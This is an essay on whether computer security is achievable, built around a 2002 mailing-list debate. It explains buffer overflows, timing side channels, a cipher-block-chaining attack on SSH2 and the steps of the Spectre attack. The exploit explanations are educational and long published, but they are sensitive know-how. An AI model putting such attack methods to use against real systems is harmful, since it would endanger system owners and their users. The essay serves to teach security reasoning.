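# Is computer security achievable? The argument from new attacks, the argument from basic defects, and what they mean for AI

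## The 2002 exchange and the terms it turns on

Computer security is the practice of keeping computers and the data on them under the rules their owners set, even when someone is trying to break those rules. It differs from ordinary reliability because it has to withstand a deliberate opponent. Most users will never notice if a word processor crashes on one document in a billion, but if a login program admits anyone who types one particular string out of a billion, an attacker will look for that string and only has to find it once.

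Engineers have worked on computer security for more than half a century and still ship programs with serious vulnerabilities, so it is reasonable to ask whether security is achievable at all. One explanation for the poor record is that attackers keep inventing methods nobody foresaw. Another is that programmers keep making the same basic mistakes. These explanations call for quite different remedies, but people often confuse them. In September 2002, Wei Dai and Harvey Newstrom distinguished them in three short messages to a mailing list on transhumanism and future technology.

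### Three messages in one evening

Dai, a computer engineer who had written the widely used cryptography library Crypto++, started the thread on 16 September. Security advisories had just reported holes in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines over an encrypted connection, and OpenSSL, an encryption library that many web servers use. The holes let an attacker elsewhere on the network run any code on the victim's machine. In *impossibility of computer security?*, Dai (2002) was disturbed that software "whose only purpose is to improve computer security" had made it worse. Both were open source, so anyone could have read the code and spotted the mistakes earlier. Dai wondered "if security is possible at all", and asked what causes the "seeming inability of human beings to write secure software".

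Newstrom, a professional security consultant, replied under the same subject line less than four hours later. "You can't prove a negative," Newstrom (2002) wrote, arguing that it is hard to prove that nobody will ever think of a new way around a piece of software. Newstrom thought that most direct attacks are easy to block and that one can prove the block works, but that human inventiveness defeats even the best designs.

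Newstrom's second point was that software keeps changing. Once engineers understand a problem, they can fix it and test the fix, but by then a new version has come out with new features and new questions. Perhaps people can write secure software but "can't write it fast enough", or can't write it as fast as others write insecure software. Newstrom expected the work to go on forever and doubted that any technology would solve the problem, but declined to say that nobody will ever write secure software.

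Dai replied that the attacks were "just plain old buffer overflows" in security software, and were not innovative, subtle or indirect. Dai agreed with Newstrom that, in general, there will always be new attacks that nobody can predict and defenders cannot keep up with the features people demand, but said that neither explanation fitted this case. Dai concluded that something more fundamental must be wrong if people cannot keep "even the simplest holes" out of programs meant to provide security.

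The two agreed that the process would be endless and that some attacks could not be foreseen, but they differed over what the latest failures were evidence of. In a message the next day, Dai mentioned having assumed until recently that people could solve such problems, and went on to worry about intruders altering uploaded minds.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and a buffer overflow

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what the system's security rules forbid. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and some never get one.

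*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) sorts vulnerabilities by whether they arise in a system's design, its implementation (the code that carries out the design), or its operation and management. An unchanged factory password belongs to the last group. Shirey adds that most systems have at least one vulnerability and are still fit to use. A flaw may be tolerable if it is very hard to exploit or if an attacker would gain little by it. But Shirey thinks it likely that someone will be motivated enough to attack when the attacks are well understood and easy to carry out and many people run the system, conditions that a buffer overflow in OpenSSH largely meets.

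A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for some piece of data, and a buffer overflow happens when the program writes past its end. Suppose a login program reserves eight bytes for a user's name. In the very next byte it keeps a flag that records whether the user is an administrator, where zero means no and anything else means yes. The following lines, in the programming language C, copy in a name of length n that has arrived over the network:

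```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    name[i] = input[i];
```

C does not check that position i is still inside the buffer. The table shows the contents of memory after a short name and after a nine-character name.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | name | name | name | name | name | name | name | name | admin flag |
| Before any input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
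| After "alice" | a | l | i | c | e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After "xxxxxxxx1" | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | 49 |

The ninth character, "1", has the numerical code 49, which overwrites the flag, so the program now treats a stranger as an administrator. The vulnerability is the missing length check, and the exploit is the nine-character name.

Real attackers usually want to do more than change one flag. When a program calls a subroutine, it stores in memory the address where it should resume afterwards. In many programs, this return address is shortly after the subroutine's buffers, so an attacker can overwrite it by sending a long enough input. If the input also contains machine instructions, and the new return address points to them, the processor will run the attacker's instructions when the subroutine ends. This is the classic way to take control of a machine with an overlong input, though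 later systems have made it harder, for example by marking data areas as non-executable.

The toy program can be repaired with one comparison that refuses the name if n is greater than 8. Programmers can also use a memory-safe language, which guarantees that a program touches only the memory it is entitled to. In the *Secure by Design Alert* that the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in 2025, CISA and the FBI class buffer overflows as "unforgivable defects" because effective remedies are well documented and manufacturers still ship the defect. Security planners had described how to exploit a buffer overflow in 1972, and the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted the early internet, used the technique in 1988.

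### What a proof covers, and what can lie outside it

The repaired program is also small enough to show what it means to prove something about a program. The claim is that no input makes the loop write outside the buffer. The loop writes only at positions i with 0 ≤ i < n, and it runs only if the check has passed, so n ≤ 8. Every position it writes to is therefore between 0 and 7, which is inside the buffer. This proof covers inputs of every length. Testing could never do that, because there are 256⁹ possible nine-byte inputs alone, which is more than 10²¹.

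Formal verification is this kind of argument carried out in full, usually with a computer checking each step. Shirey defines verification in computer security as comparing two levels of description of a system: a security model against a specification, a specification against source code, or source code against the machine code that runs. Under this definition, a proof shows that one description matches another, but it doesn't cover anything that neither description mentions.

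Timing is the standard example. Newstrom described a login service with good encryption and error messages that revealed nothing. The service refused a nonexistent username at once, but it took a moment to refuse a real username with a wrong password because it ran the password calculation first. By timing the refusals, an attacker could tell which usernames were real without breaking the encryption. Security engineers call this a side channel, a leak of information through something nobody meant as output, such as delay, power consumption or noise. According to Newstrom, nobody had thought to look at the timing before, and once someone had, the leak was trivial to block. A designer can have the service do the same amount of work whether or not the username exists.

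Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model specifies what an attacker is assumed to be able and unable to do. Rescorla's *SSL and TLS* illustrates the need for one with an unbreakable safe. The safe protects papers from burglars, but a video camera hidden in the office will still record them whenever their owner takes them out to read.

In 2003, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, set out a general threat model for its protocol designers. As the IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* recounts, designers were to assume that the two computers in a conversation had not been compromised and that the attacker had nearly complete control of the channel between them. By that standard, the overflows Dai complained about are hard to excuse. An attacker who controls the channel can send any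 bytes, so a network program has to survive all of them, and its programmers knew this when they wrote it. The timing leak is less clear. The same attacker can time the replies, and a designer could in principle have worked that out, but the designers had been guarding the content of the messages, not the delay between them.

### New attacks, subtle instances and basic defects

Dai's remark that the attacks were not "innovative, or subtle, or indirect" hints that attacks can be hard to foresee in more than one way. Many real vulnerabilities are neither brilliant novelties nor stupid mistakes, though participants in the debate tend to consider only those two categories.

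A new attack is of a kind that defenders had not described before, so no existing rule or test covered it. Newstrom's timing leak is meant as an example. A basic defect is a simple instance of a long-known kind of defect with a documented fix. The unchecked eight-byte buffer is about as basic as a defect can be. Subtle instances fall between the two. They belong to a known kind of defect but are hard to find because they depend on an unusual combination of conditions.

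Dai had published a good example of a subtle instance seven months earlier, in *an attack against SSH2 protocol* (2002). SSH2 is the protocol that OpenSSH implements, the set of rules by which the two machines talk. It commonly encrypted data in a mode called cipher block chaining, which cuts the message into blocks and mixes each block with the encrypted form of the one before it. Write P for a block of the original message, C for its encrypted form, E for the encryption function and ⊕ for the bitwise operation XOR, which undoes itself when applied twice. Then

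Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁).

The cryptographer Phil Rogaway had already observed that this mode is unsafe if an attacker can choose the next block of text after seeing the encrypted block that will be mixed with it. Dai noticed that SSH2 met this condition, because it used the last encrypted block of each packet, which was visible on the network, to start encrypting the next. SSH2 also carried several streams of data under a single key, so someone able to insert text into one stream could probe another.

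The probe works as follows. The attacker suspects that some earlier secret block Pᵢ was equal to x, and arranges for a later block to be

Pⱼ = x ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁.

During encryption, the two copies of Cⱼ₋₁ cancel, which leaves Cⱼ = E(x ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁). This equals Cᵢ if the guess was right and differs otherwise, so the attacker can check the guess by comparing the two encrypted blocks, without learning the key.

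The attack was hard to carry out in practice. The first four bytes of every packet had to hold its length, and if the largest packet was 2¹⁶ bytes, the first two had to be zero. An attacker would therefore wait about 65,000 packets on average for a chance to insert a usable block. Dai still thought success very possible in some situations and recommended moving the protocol to other encryption modes. No routine check would have caught this flaw. Finding it required knowing Rogaway's result and how SSH2 chained its packets and mixed its streams, and then connecting these facts. Dai therefore had direct experience of a subtle attack on this very protocol, which gives some weight to the complaint that the September holes were not subtle.

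The boundaries between the categories shift over time, and people will disagree about particular cases. Once someone describes a new attack, it becomes a known kind, and once the fix is in the manuals, a programmer who leaves a simple case of it in a product has left a basic defect. This happened with buffer overflows. New attacks therefore lead to new kinds of basic defect later, so the two explanations of insecurity are less independent than they look. The distinction still matters because each category calls for a different defense. Better habits and tools ought to remove basic defects. Subtle instances of known kinds need scarce expertise, or tools that can search unusual combinations of conditions. Against a new attack, defenders have to rely on general precautions that don't depend on knowing the method in advance.

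### Four claims inside "security is unachievable"

"Unachievable" is ambiguous too. Someone who says that computer security is unachievable may mean any of the following:

- No system is secure.
- Nobody can prove that a system is secure.
- Nobody can know that a system is secure.
- People will not, in practice, build secure systems.

If no system is secure, then nobody can prove or know that one is, because nobody can prove or know a falsehood. The reverse does not follow, because a program may be free of vulnerabilities even if no one has shown it, just as a mathematical statement may be true before anyone proves it. Knowledge also doesn't require proof, at least as knowledge is ordinarily understood. If skilled burglars have failed to open a lock for thirty years, its owner has good grounds for trusting it without a proof. And people may keep building insecure systems out of haste, habit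 or thrift even if secure ones are possible and somebody knows how to prove them secure.

People often mistake one claim about security for another. On a cryptography mailing list, Smith (1999) defended the slogan "If it's programmable it's vulnerable" against a correspondent who took it to mean that no attack can be defended against. Smith replied that universal quantifiers, the words "all" and "no", need careful use. A programmable system may be vulnerable to some attack and still withstand many others. Whether a system is secure also depends on the threat model. If the attacker can do anything, including planting cameras and bribing staff, it is true but not very interesting that no system is secure.

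In the 2002 thread, Bradbury (2002) came closest to claiming that no system is secure, but said only that any single system is unlikely to be completely secure. Sandberg (2002) argued from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that "in some sense there is no solution". Leitl (2002) rejected the yes-or-no question and called security a continuum.

Newstrom's main claim was that it seemed hard to prove that nobody will think of a technique outside everything the designers considered. A proof needs a defined range of cases to cover, and "whatever someone may one day think of" does not supply one. This claim is narrower than the slogan attached to it, "you can't prove a negative", which is false as a rule of logic. The philosopher Steven Hales argues in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005) that one can prove negatives to the same extent that one can prove anything. For example, it took three lines to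 prove that no input makes the repaired loop write outside its buffer. Newstrom did not deny that such negatives can be proved, and had said that defences against direct attacks are mostly provable. A natural further conclusion is that nobody can know a system to be secure against every future technique, but Newstrom did not state this explicitly.

Newstrom's second point supports the claim about practice. If people cannot secure software as fast as they change it, the software in use at any time will be insecure, however good their methods are.

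Dai concluded from evidence about practice that human beings seem unable to write secure software, even when the holes are simple and the programmers are specialists. This is narrower than Dai's opening question, whether security is possible at all, which sounds like a doubt about every system. Dai conceded that defenders will never foresee every attack, which comes close to granting Newstrom's claim about proof, but Dai's argument does not depend on it. Both held that people in practice fail to build secure systems, but they gave different reasons. Newstrom's reason was speed, which suggests that a program that stopped changing could eventually become safe. Dai attributed the failure to a deeper incapacity that shows up even in simple cases, but could not say in 2002 what it was.

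Ten years later, Dai returned to the same two programs in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, a post about priorities in work on advanced AI, and still found it striking that dedicated security software had let attackers in. By then Dai described the problem in terms of economics, which seemed to favour the attacker in every field of security except cryptography. That exception is large enough that Dai should not be read as saying that nothing can be secure.

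## The argument from unpredictable new attacks

Newstrom put the argument from new attacks in a few sentences. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. A secure system withstands every attack, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.
2. Designers can test for a failure, or prove that it cannot happen, only if somebody has described it.
3. People keep finding ways in that nobody had described.
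4. So nobody can show that the list of described failures is complete.
5. So nobody can show that a system is secure.

Some writers go on to conclude that no system is secure. Newstrom did not.

The opening premise is demanding, but security researchers hold it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, quotes the computer scientist Fred Schneider's definition, on which a secure system must "defend against all possible attacks, including those unknown to the ...". There is good reason to define it that way, because people whose files have been stolen do not much care whether the thief's method was already known.

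### Newstrom's example was 23 years old

Newstrom argued that people keep finding attacks that nobody has described before, and cited the login service whose response times revealed which usernames were real. Newstrom said that nobody had thought to look at the timing before.

Morris and Thompson (1979) had already described the same leak in *Password Security*. They found it in the login program of Unix, the operating system they worked on at Bell Laboratories. The program took about half a second longer to respond when the user name was real. By the time the paper appeared, they had closed the leak by running the slow password encryption whether or not the name was real.

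Timing leaks in password checks are older still. Openwall, a security project, lists one that revealed passwords one character at a time in TENEX, a time-sharing system of the 1960s and early 1970s. If an attacker can tell how many leading characters of a guess are right, an eight-letter lower-case password takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, while blind guessing might take 26⁸, or about 200 billion.

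By 2002, timing attacks had also broken encryption itself. In *Announce*, Kocher (1995) told a cryptography mailing list that attackers could find secret keys by measuring how long a computer takes to process messages. Netscape, which had designed SSL, gave Kocher a $1,000 prize for the discovery. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) describes the attack in full. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, the holder of a secret number x computes yˣ mod n, where y is the incoming message and n is public. A simple program works through the binary digits of x in order and does an extra multiplication only when a digit is 1.

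An attacker who already knows the earlier digits can work out, for each message, how long the next extra multiplication would take if it happened. If the messages for which it would be slow also have longer measured times overall, the next digit is probably 1; otherwise it is probably 0. The attacker repeats this for each digit, so a 256-digit key requires a few hundred small decisions instead of a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys. In a test with 250 timings at a time, Kocher's method distinguished a right guess about the next piece of the key from a wrong one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials. The attacker can also detect mistakes, because after a wrong guess the predicted times no longer match the later measurements.

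Even this was only partly new. Kocher wrote that timing channels were already known to leak data, but that people would intuitively expect the leak to be small, so it was surprising that the attack recovered the whole key.

So Newstrom's example is a basic defect, and a simple one. Two well-known engineers had described this kind of defect, and how to fix it, in a leading computing journal 23 years earlier. It was new only to the people who built the service. Designers who have missed a published attack can be told about it, and their tools can check for it, so the argument needs attacks that were new to everyone. One poor example does not show that there are none, but it is a reason to check, whenever someone calls an attack unforeseeable, whether it was new to everyone or only to the people who built the system.

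### What no observation can show

Herley, a Microsoft researcher, made a precise and true claim close to Newstrom's slogan about proving a negative. Let x be a system, a password or anything else that people use to protect something, and let Y be the set of all x that will avoid bad outcomes. A successful attack shows that x is outside Y, but no observation can show that x is in Y, because a bad outcome may still come however long x has lasted.

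Suppose an expert claims that some measure is necessary for security. If X is the set of systems that use the measure, the claim is that every member of Y, the set of secure systems, is also in X. To refute it, a critic would have to find a secure system that does not use the measure. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no observation can refute the claim. For example, Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the rule that passwords must be longer, because someone may guess the password tomorrow.

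By contrast, to claim that a measure is sufficient for security is to claim that every system using it is secure, so a single break-in at such a system refutes the claim.

| Claim | In terms of sets | What would refute it | Can anyone observe that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure is necessary | Y ⊆ X | A secure system without the measure | No |
| The measure is sufficient | X ⊆ Y | A successful attack on a system with the measure | Yes |
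| No system is secure | Y is empty | A secure system | No |

Herley is mainly interested in the damage done by claims that a security measure is necessary. A newly discovered attack can add a measure to the list of things everyone must do, but no discovery can remove one, so advice piles up. Using a different password everywhere is sufficient protection against a breach at one site, but someone who treats this as necessary and has 100 accounts with reasonably random passwords must memorise 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to learning the first 1,362 places of π. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, he said that experts had got a lot wrong about passwords and had taken decades to find out.

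The bottom row of the table is a problem for the pessimist. If nobody can observe that a system is secure, then no experience could refute the claim that no system is secure. The claim would seem just as well supported in a world with many secure systems, as long as some others kept getting broken. Anyone who asserts it therefore needs an argument that doesn't rest on the fact that systems keep getting broken.

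Herley argues that a mathematical proof does not avoid the difficulty, because it has to start from assumptions about the attacker. Designers who wrongly assume that attackers cannot factor large numbers will eventually learn of their mistake from a successful attack, but they will never discover the mistake if they assume that attackers can and will do something that no attacker ever does. Herley says explicitly that this is not a criticism of proofs that a design is sufficient for a stated purpose. Those proofs remain valid, and they are what most engineers want.

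A claim that a design is sufficient can be refuted, so there is more reason to trust it when attempts to refute it fail. Morris and Thompson published their password scheme and invited people to attack it because they thought this would save trouble later. When a design has withstood years of serious attacks, its users have learned something about its security, though not that the design is in Y.

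The result also depends on leaving the future open-ended, as Herley says. Anyone able to recognise a break-in can check the claim "Nobody will break into this server before 2030" on 1 January 2030. Most owners would be content with protection for a fixed period, which might be an hour for a bank's session key or fifty years for a government document. We can observe whether a system was secure for a fixed period, but only once the period is over, which does not help someone deciding today whether to trust it.

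That person faces a version of an old puzzle, which is that the past doesn't guarantee the future. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, introduces it with Bertrand Russell's question of why we are all convinced that the sun will rise tomorrow. Computer security is harder to predict than the sunrise because attackers study the system and learn from each other's failures. A quiet year is therefore weaker evidence about the next year than a sunrise is about the next sunrise.

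### Properties that nobody thought to require

Herley's argument would hold even if nobody ever invented another attack. The reason a system that meets all its designers' goals can still be attacked successfully lies in how the designers choose those goals. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) starts from the general aims everybody agrees on, that an attacker should not read, change or disrupt what they have no right to. It is harder to say which concrete properties a program must have to achieve this, and Böhme argues that some of them are discovered only when somebody exploits their absence.

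One of Böhme's examples is Markup, an image editor that Google shipped with its Android phone system in 2018. Users could crop a picture before sharing it, but researchers found in 2023 that the program only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left it in the file. Someone who cropped a photograph to hide a credit card number might have shared the number anyway. It is now obvious that cropping must delete the unwanted part, but this was not hard to foresee. A tester who wondered why a cropped picture took up as much space as the original would have found the problem in an afternoon. The developers evidently did not think of the requirement, but that does not show that they could not have.

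A 1984 experiment is a better example. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen obtained two weeks' access to a computer that enforced the Bell–LaPadula policy, a set of military rules that let information move from a less secret level to a more secret one but never back. Cohen had never used that type of machine, but after 26 hours of computer time he demonstrated a virus that spread from one user to another and from a lower level to a higher one. The virus exploited no flaw in the system, because a virus is information and the policy allowed information to move up. The designers had written the rules to keep secrets in and had put no limit on harmful material coming from below.

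Here the system met its specification and was still open to attack. The missing property was already partly known, however. Cohen discusses an earlier policy, the Biba model, which would have limited the virus by restricting the flow of less trustworthy material into more trustworthy programs.

Böhme relies most heavily on the case of Spectre, a family of attacks on processors that became public in January 2018. It compromised systems including seL4, a small operating-system kernel that came with a machine-checked proof that it kept each program's secrets from the others. *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (2025), a shorter essay by Böhme, draws the lesson that it took somebody curious to discover that code handling secrets must run in constant time, meaning that it takes the same time whatever the secret is.

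That history is not quite right, because Kocher had called constant time the "most obvious way to prevent timing attacks" in 1996. He had also warned that it would be hard to achieve, partly because data already in a processor's fast memory arrives sooner. The requirement that nobody had publicly made before Spectre was narrower and concerned instructions that a processor carries out and then cancels.

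### How Spectre works

A processor can do hundreds of simple steps in the time it takes to fetch a value from main memory. To avoid waiting, it keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. When a program reaches a fork and the value that decides which branch to take has not yet arrived, the processor saves its current state, predicts that the program will take the branch it has usually taken before, and carries on. This technique, called speculative execution, saves time when the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores the saved state and takes the other branch, so the program's results are unaffected.

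*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that designers assumed these errors had no security implications, since the processor undid them. But data that the processor had fetched by mistake stayed in the cache.

The victim in their main example is a program containing these two lines:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

An outsider supplies x. The first line is the kind of length check that fixes a buffer overflow. It lets the program look up entry x of array1 only if array1 is long enough to contain it. As written, the program is correct. To see how the attack works, suppose that array1 starts at memory address 1000 and holds 16 bytes, and that a secret byte with the value 83 is stored elsewhere in the program's memory, at address 5000.

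1. The attacker calls the code several times with permitted values of x, such as 3 or 7. The processor's predictor comes to expect that x will pass the check.
2. The attacker arranges for array1_size and array2 to be absent from the cache, for instance by reading a lot of other data to push them out.
3. The attacker calls the code with x = 4000. Entry 4000 of array1 would be at address 1000 + 4000 = 5000, where the secret is.
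4. The processor needs array1_size to do the check and has to wait for it. Meanwhile it predicts that x will pass, reads the secret byte 83, multiplies it by 256 and fetches entry 21,248 of array2 into the cache.
5. The size arrives. Since 4000 is not less than 16, the processor cancels what it has done. The program never receives the secret, and y does not change.
6. The attacker times a read of array2 at each of the 256 positions 0, 256, 512 and so on. The read at 21,248 is fast, because that entry is still in the cache. Dividing by 256 gives 83.

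The cache holds memory in chunks of 64 or 128 bytes. Multiplying by 256 gives each possible value of the secret byte its own chunk, so the attacker can tell the values apart. To read the next secret byte, the attacker adds one to x and starts again.

An unoptimised version of this program read about 10 kilobytes a second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language web pages use to run programs in a visitor's browser, and it read Chrome's private memory. Chrome's developers had made its clock imprecise to hinder timing attacks, so the researchers started a second process that kept counting, and used its count as a clock. They confirmed the vulnerability on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based chips in popular phones, and estimated that billions of devices used susceptible processor designs.

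Spectre is much better evidence for Newstrom's view than the login service was. Programmers who had followed every rule published at the time, including the rule about checking lengths, had written code that leaked. Earlier researchers had published ways to learn secrets from the cache and from the branch predictor, but nobody had publicly combined these with cancelled instructions in this way until Kocher and others did, more than twenty years after Kocher's first timing paper. They then learned that researchers at Google had independently reached partly overlapping results. This suggests that skilled people who looked in the right place could find the attack, but the discovery came too late for the designers who had already shipped the chips.

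Once the attack was public, researchers began to treat the missing requirement like any other. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences, covers formal definitions of security that take speculation into account, and the developers of seL4 are now formalising protection against timing channels, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. Böhme replies that the new requirement must take a specific form. Engineers might forbid speculation on branches that depend on a secret, make the number of cache hits independent of secrets, or switch off every optimisation that depends on data. Any rule weaker than the last leaves other optimisations for an attacker to try, and future processors will bring more. This seems correct, and it means that nobody can say when the list of required properties was complete.

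Yet some people were safe from these attacks before anyone had thought of them. In every attack that Kocher and colleagues demonstrated, the attacker's code ran on the victim's own machine, and the researchers saw no sign that an attacker on one processor could manipulate the predictor of another. An owner who kept strangers' programs off the machine that held the secrets, simply out of general caution, had already blocked all the demonstrated attacks. The second premise of the argument is therefore too strong, because designers can sometimes rule out unknown attacks by removing something that a whole range of attacks would need.

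Cohen's paper proves that if no information can pass between two parts of a system, no virus can spread between them. The proof doesn't depend on how any virus works, so it applies to all future viruses as well as known ones. Cohen called this policy isolationism and thought it unacceptable for people who want to benefit from each other's work. Cohen also set aside covert paths, the unofficial routes by which information might leak across, and Spectre is an example of such a path. The guarantee therefore holds only if the isolation is complete, but relying on that one assumption is much better than having to anticipate every possible virus.

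### What undecidability does and does not forbid

Some people think mathematics has already settled the question. In the 2002 thread, Sandberg appealed to Gödel and Turing. In *Ruling over unruly programs*, Garfinkel (2003) told security managers that their problems were "fundamentally unsolvable" because of a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936. In a 2006 talk, *Turing Around the Security Problem*, Cowan promised to show how Turing's work leads to the result that reliably building secure software is "provably impossible". Cowan was a security expert who had developed StackGuard, a well-known defence against buffer overflows.

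Turing's theorem is about predicting whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always correctly determines, from any program's text, whether that program halts or runs forever. Then one can write a program C that runs H on C's own text, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H's output about C is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist, and the halting problem is undecidable.

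Henry Rice extended this in 1951 to nearly everything one might want to know about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and shows that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. Take the property of sending the password file to a stranger, and suppose that D is a checker that always detects it. Given any program P, seal P off so that its own actions have no outside effect, and build a new program:

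Q = run the sealed P to the end, then send the password file to a stranger.

A perfect detector D would decide, for any program, whether it ever sends a certain file. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P and then sends the file. Q sends the file if P halts and never reaches that step if P runs forever, so applying D to Q would reveal whether P halts. No algorithm can decide that for every P, so D cannot exist. Evans uses this construction for viruses in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, with infection as the final step.

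Cohen had reached the result for viruses more directly. Let D be any procedure meant to tell viruses from other programs. One can write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as harmless. If D classifies it as a virus, it infects nothing and so is not a virus. If D classifies it as harmless, it infects other programs and so is a virus.

These proofs are correct, and they rule out a scanner that people would very much like to have, one that always gives the right answer about any program. They show that for every checker there is some program that it gets wrong or never finishes with. But there is no program that every checker fails on. A checker that answers "safe" to everything and a checker that answers "unsafe" to everything can't both be wrong about the same program. This doesn't tell us which one is right, but it shows that undecidability is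 never a property of a single program.

Garfinkel missed this when he wrote that "you can't prove that your copy of Windows isn't silently recording every password". Proving it might be hopelessly laborious, but Turing's theorem does not forbid it. A reader, Kostadin Koruchev, pointed out under the article that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs and that "nobody cares about arbitrary program", since people care about the ones they receive.

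People who build software are in an even better position, because they choose which program to write. In any fixed, reliable proof system, some safe programs have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, a computer could decide whether any given program is safe by searching for a proof while also running the program on every input to look for a violation, since one of the two searches would eventually succeed. Rice's theorem rules out any such general method. But developers who want a proof can avoid writing the unprovable programs. *The Humble Programmer* (Dijkstra, 1972) recommends developing a program and its proof together, rather than writing the program first and looking for a proof afterwards. The repaired loop was simple enough to have a three-line proof.

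The same idea gives a practical checker, which requires every program to come with a proof of safety and refuses any program without a valid one. Checking a finished proof is routine, unlike finding one. The checker will reject some safe programs, and programmers will have to rewrite them in a form it can accept. Compilers for many programming languages already do this when they reject code that might mix up text and numbers.

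Evans also replies that real computers have finite memory, while the theorems assume infinite memory. In principle, one could run a real machine until it either stopped or repeated an earlier state. This is little help in practice, because a computer with even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The point about choosing one's program is a stronger reply.

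Undecidability is also the wrong kind of obstacle for Newstrom's argument. It limits what a machine can work out about a property that somebody has already written down, but before Spectre nobody had written down the relevant property. Even with a device that could answer every halting question, designers in 2017 would not have known to ask it about cancelled instructions.

### From "cannot be known secure" to "is not secure"

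Newstrom did not take the remaining step, which is to conclude that an attack will succeed because nobody can rule it out. That conclusion does not follow. Nobody can know for certain that Herley's six-letter password will never be guessed, but this doesn't mean that someone will guess it.

Böhme comes close to making the inference. He asks whether anyone can guarantee the absence of security flaws, gives many reasons to think not, and concludes that "we must assume" exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system. This is sensible advice, because an unprepared owner may lose everything in a break-in, whereas preparing for one that never comes wastes some money. But the claim that every such system actually has exploitable flaws needs evidence about actual systems, and reasons for doubting that anyone can guarantee security don't provide it.

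There is such evidence. Böhme mentions that at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024 one person, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox. If one person can break into four such heavily defended browsers, it is reasonable to expect flaws in other programs of that size. But this is an ordinary generalisation from experience. It gives little reason to expect flaws in small programs, and it would be just as strong if all the flaws were of a kind known since 1972.

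The argument establishes that nobody can prove a system secure if "secure" means able to resist every technique anyone may ever devise, with no assumptions about the attacker or the machine. But people can prove some systems secure once they specify a property and a threat model, as the repaired loop shows. The argument also does not establish that no system is secure, which is another of the four things "security is unachievable" might mean.

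By ordinary standards, a long record of failed attacks can be enough to know that a system is secure, as with the burglars' lock. If knowledge required certainty, nobody could know this, but nobody could know that the sun will rise either. Still, such a record can be misleading. Before Spectre, processors had executed instructions speculatively for many years with no known leak of this kind, but that record turned out to reflect only the attacks people had tried. A good record for a complicated machine is therefore much better evidence that it resists the usual attacks than that it resists all of them.

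The remaining reading is that people will not, in practice, build secure systems. Unpredictable attacks alone cannot establish this, because it depends on how often they occur. Most owners would consider a system very secure if it resisted everything except one brilliant new method every ten or twenty years. Newstrom's complaint about the speed of change is more relevant to practice, and so is a remark Böhme makes in passing while surveying types of attack. Böhme writes that the largest class of security flaws today comes from undefined behaviour, particularly memory-unsafe code, and the first example listed is the buffer overflow.

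## The argument from basic defects

Dai's argument, that simple holes in security software point to a deeper cause than new attacks, is strongest as a comparison between the programmers who write that software and other programmers. Security programmers ought to do best, because they know the published attacks, which their product exists to stop, and they publish their code so that anyone can check it. If insecurity came mainly from attacks that nobody could foresee, the holes in their programs would mainly be open to such attacks. Yet OpenSSH and OpenSSL had holes caused by a kind of mistake that security planners had described thirty years earlier, so strangers could have taken over machines running these programs even if nobody had invented a new attack since 1972. Programmers with less reason to think about security presumably do worse.

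The argument has some weak points. Two programs are a small sample, and people tend to find simple flaws first, so the flaws that become public tend to be simpler than the ones still hidden. An expert in encryption may also be only an average C programmer. The argument also depends on the holes having been as simple as Dai said.

### Were they "plain old buffer overflows"?

The holes that fit Dai's description became public in June and July 2002. OpenSSL (2002) announced four overflows found in a security review by two firms, A.L. Digital and The Bunker, and funded by DARPA, the American military research agency. Two of them affected released versions on ordinary machines. In one, a client connecting with SSL2, an old version of the encryption protocol, sent the server a master key, and the server did not check that the key fitted its buffer. In the other, a server could overflow a client's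 buffer by sending an oversized session ID. Both are the same mistake as the unchecked eight-byte name. A third overflow, also from an oversized key, affected only test versions with a particular login system switched on.

In the fourth, the buffers programmers had set aside for numbers written as text were too small on 64-bit machines. A 32-bit number has at most ten decimal digits, while a 64-bit number can have twenty, so code that was correct on a 32-bit machine could overflow its buffer on a 64-bit one.

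OpenSSL announced a fifth flaw at the same time, in the code that reads certificates and other structured data. Certain invalid encodings could "confuse" that code. Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, described the flaw as a possible way to crash programs, not as an overflow.

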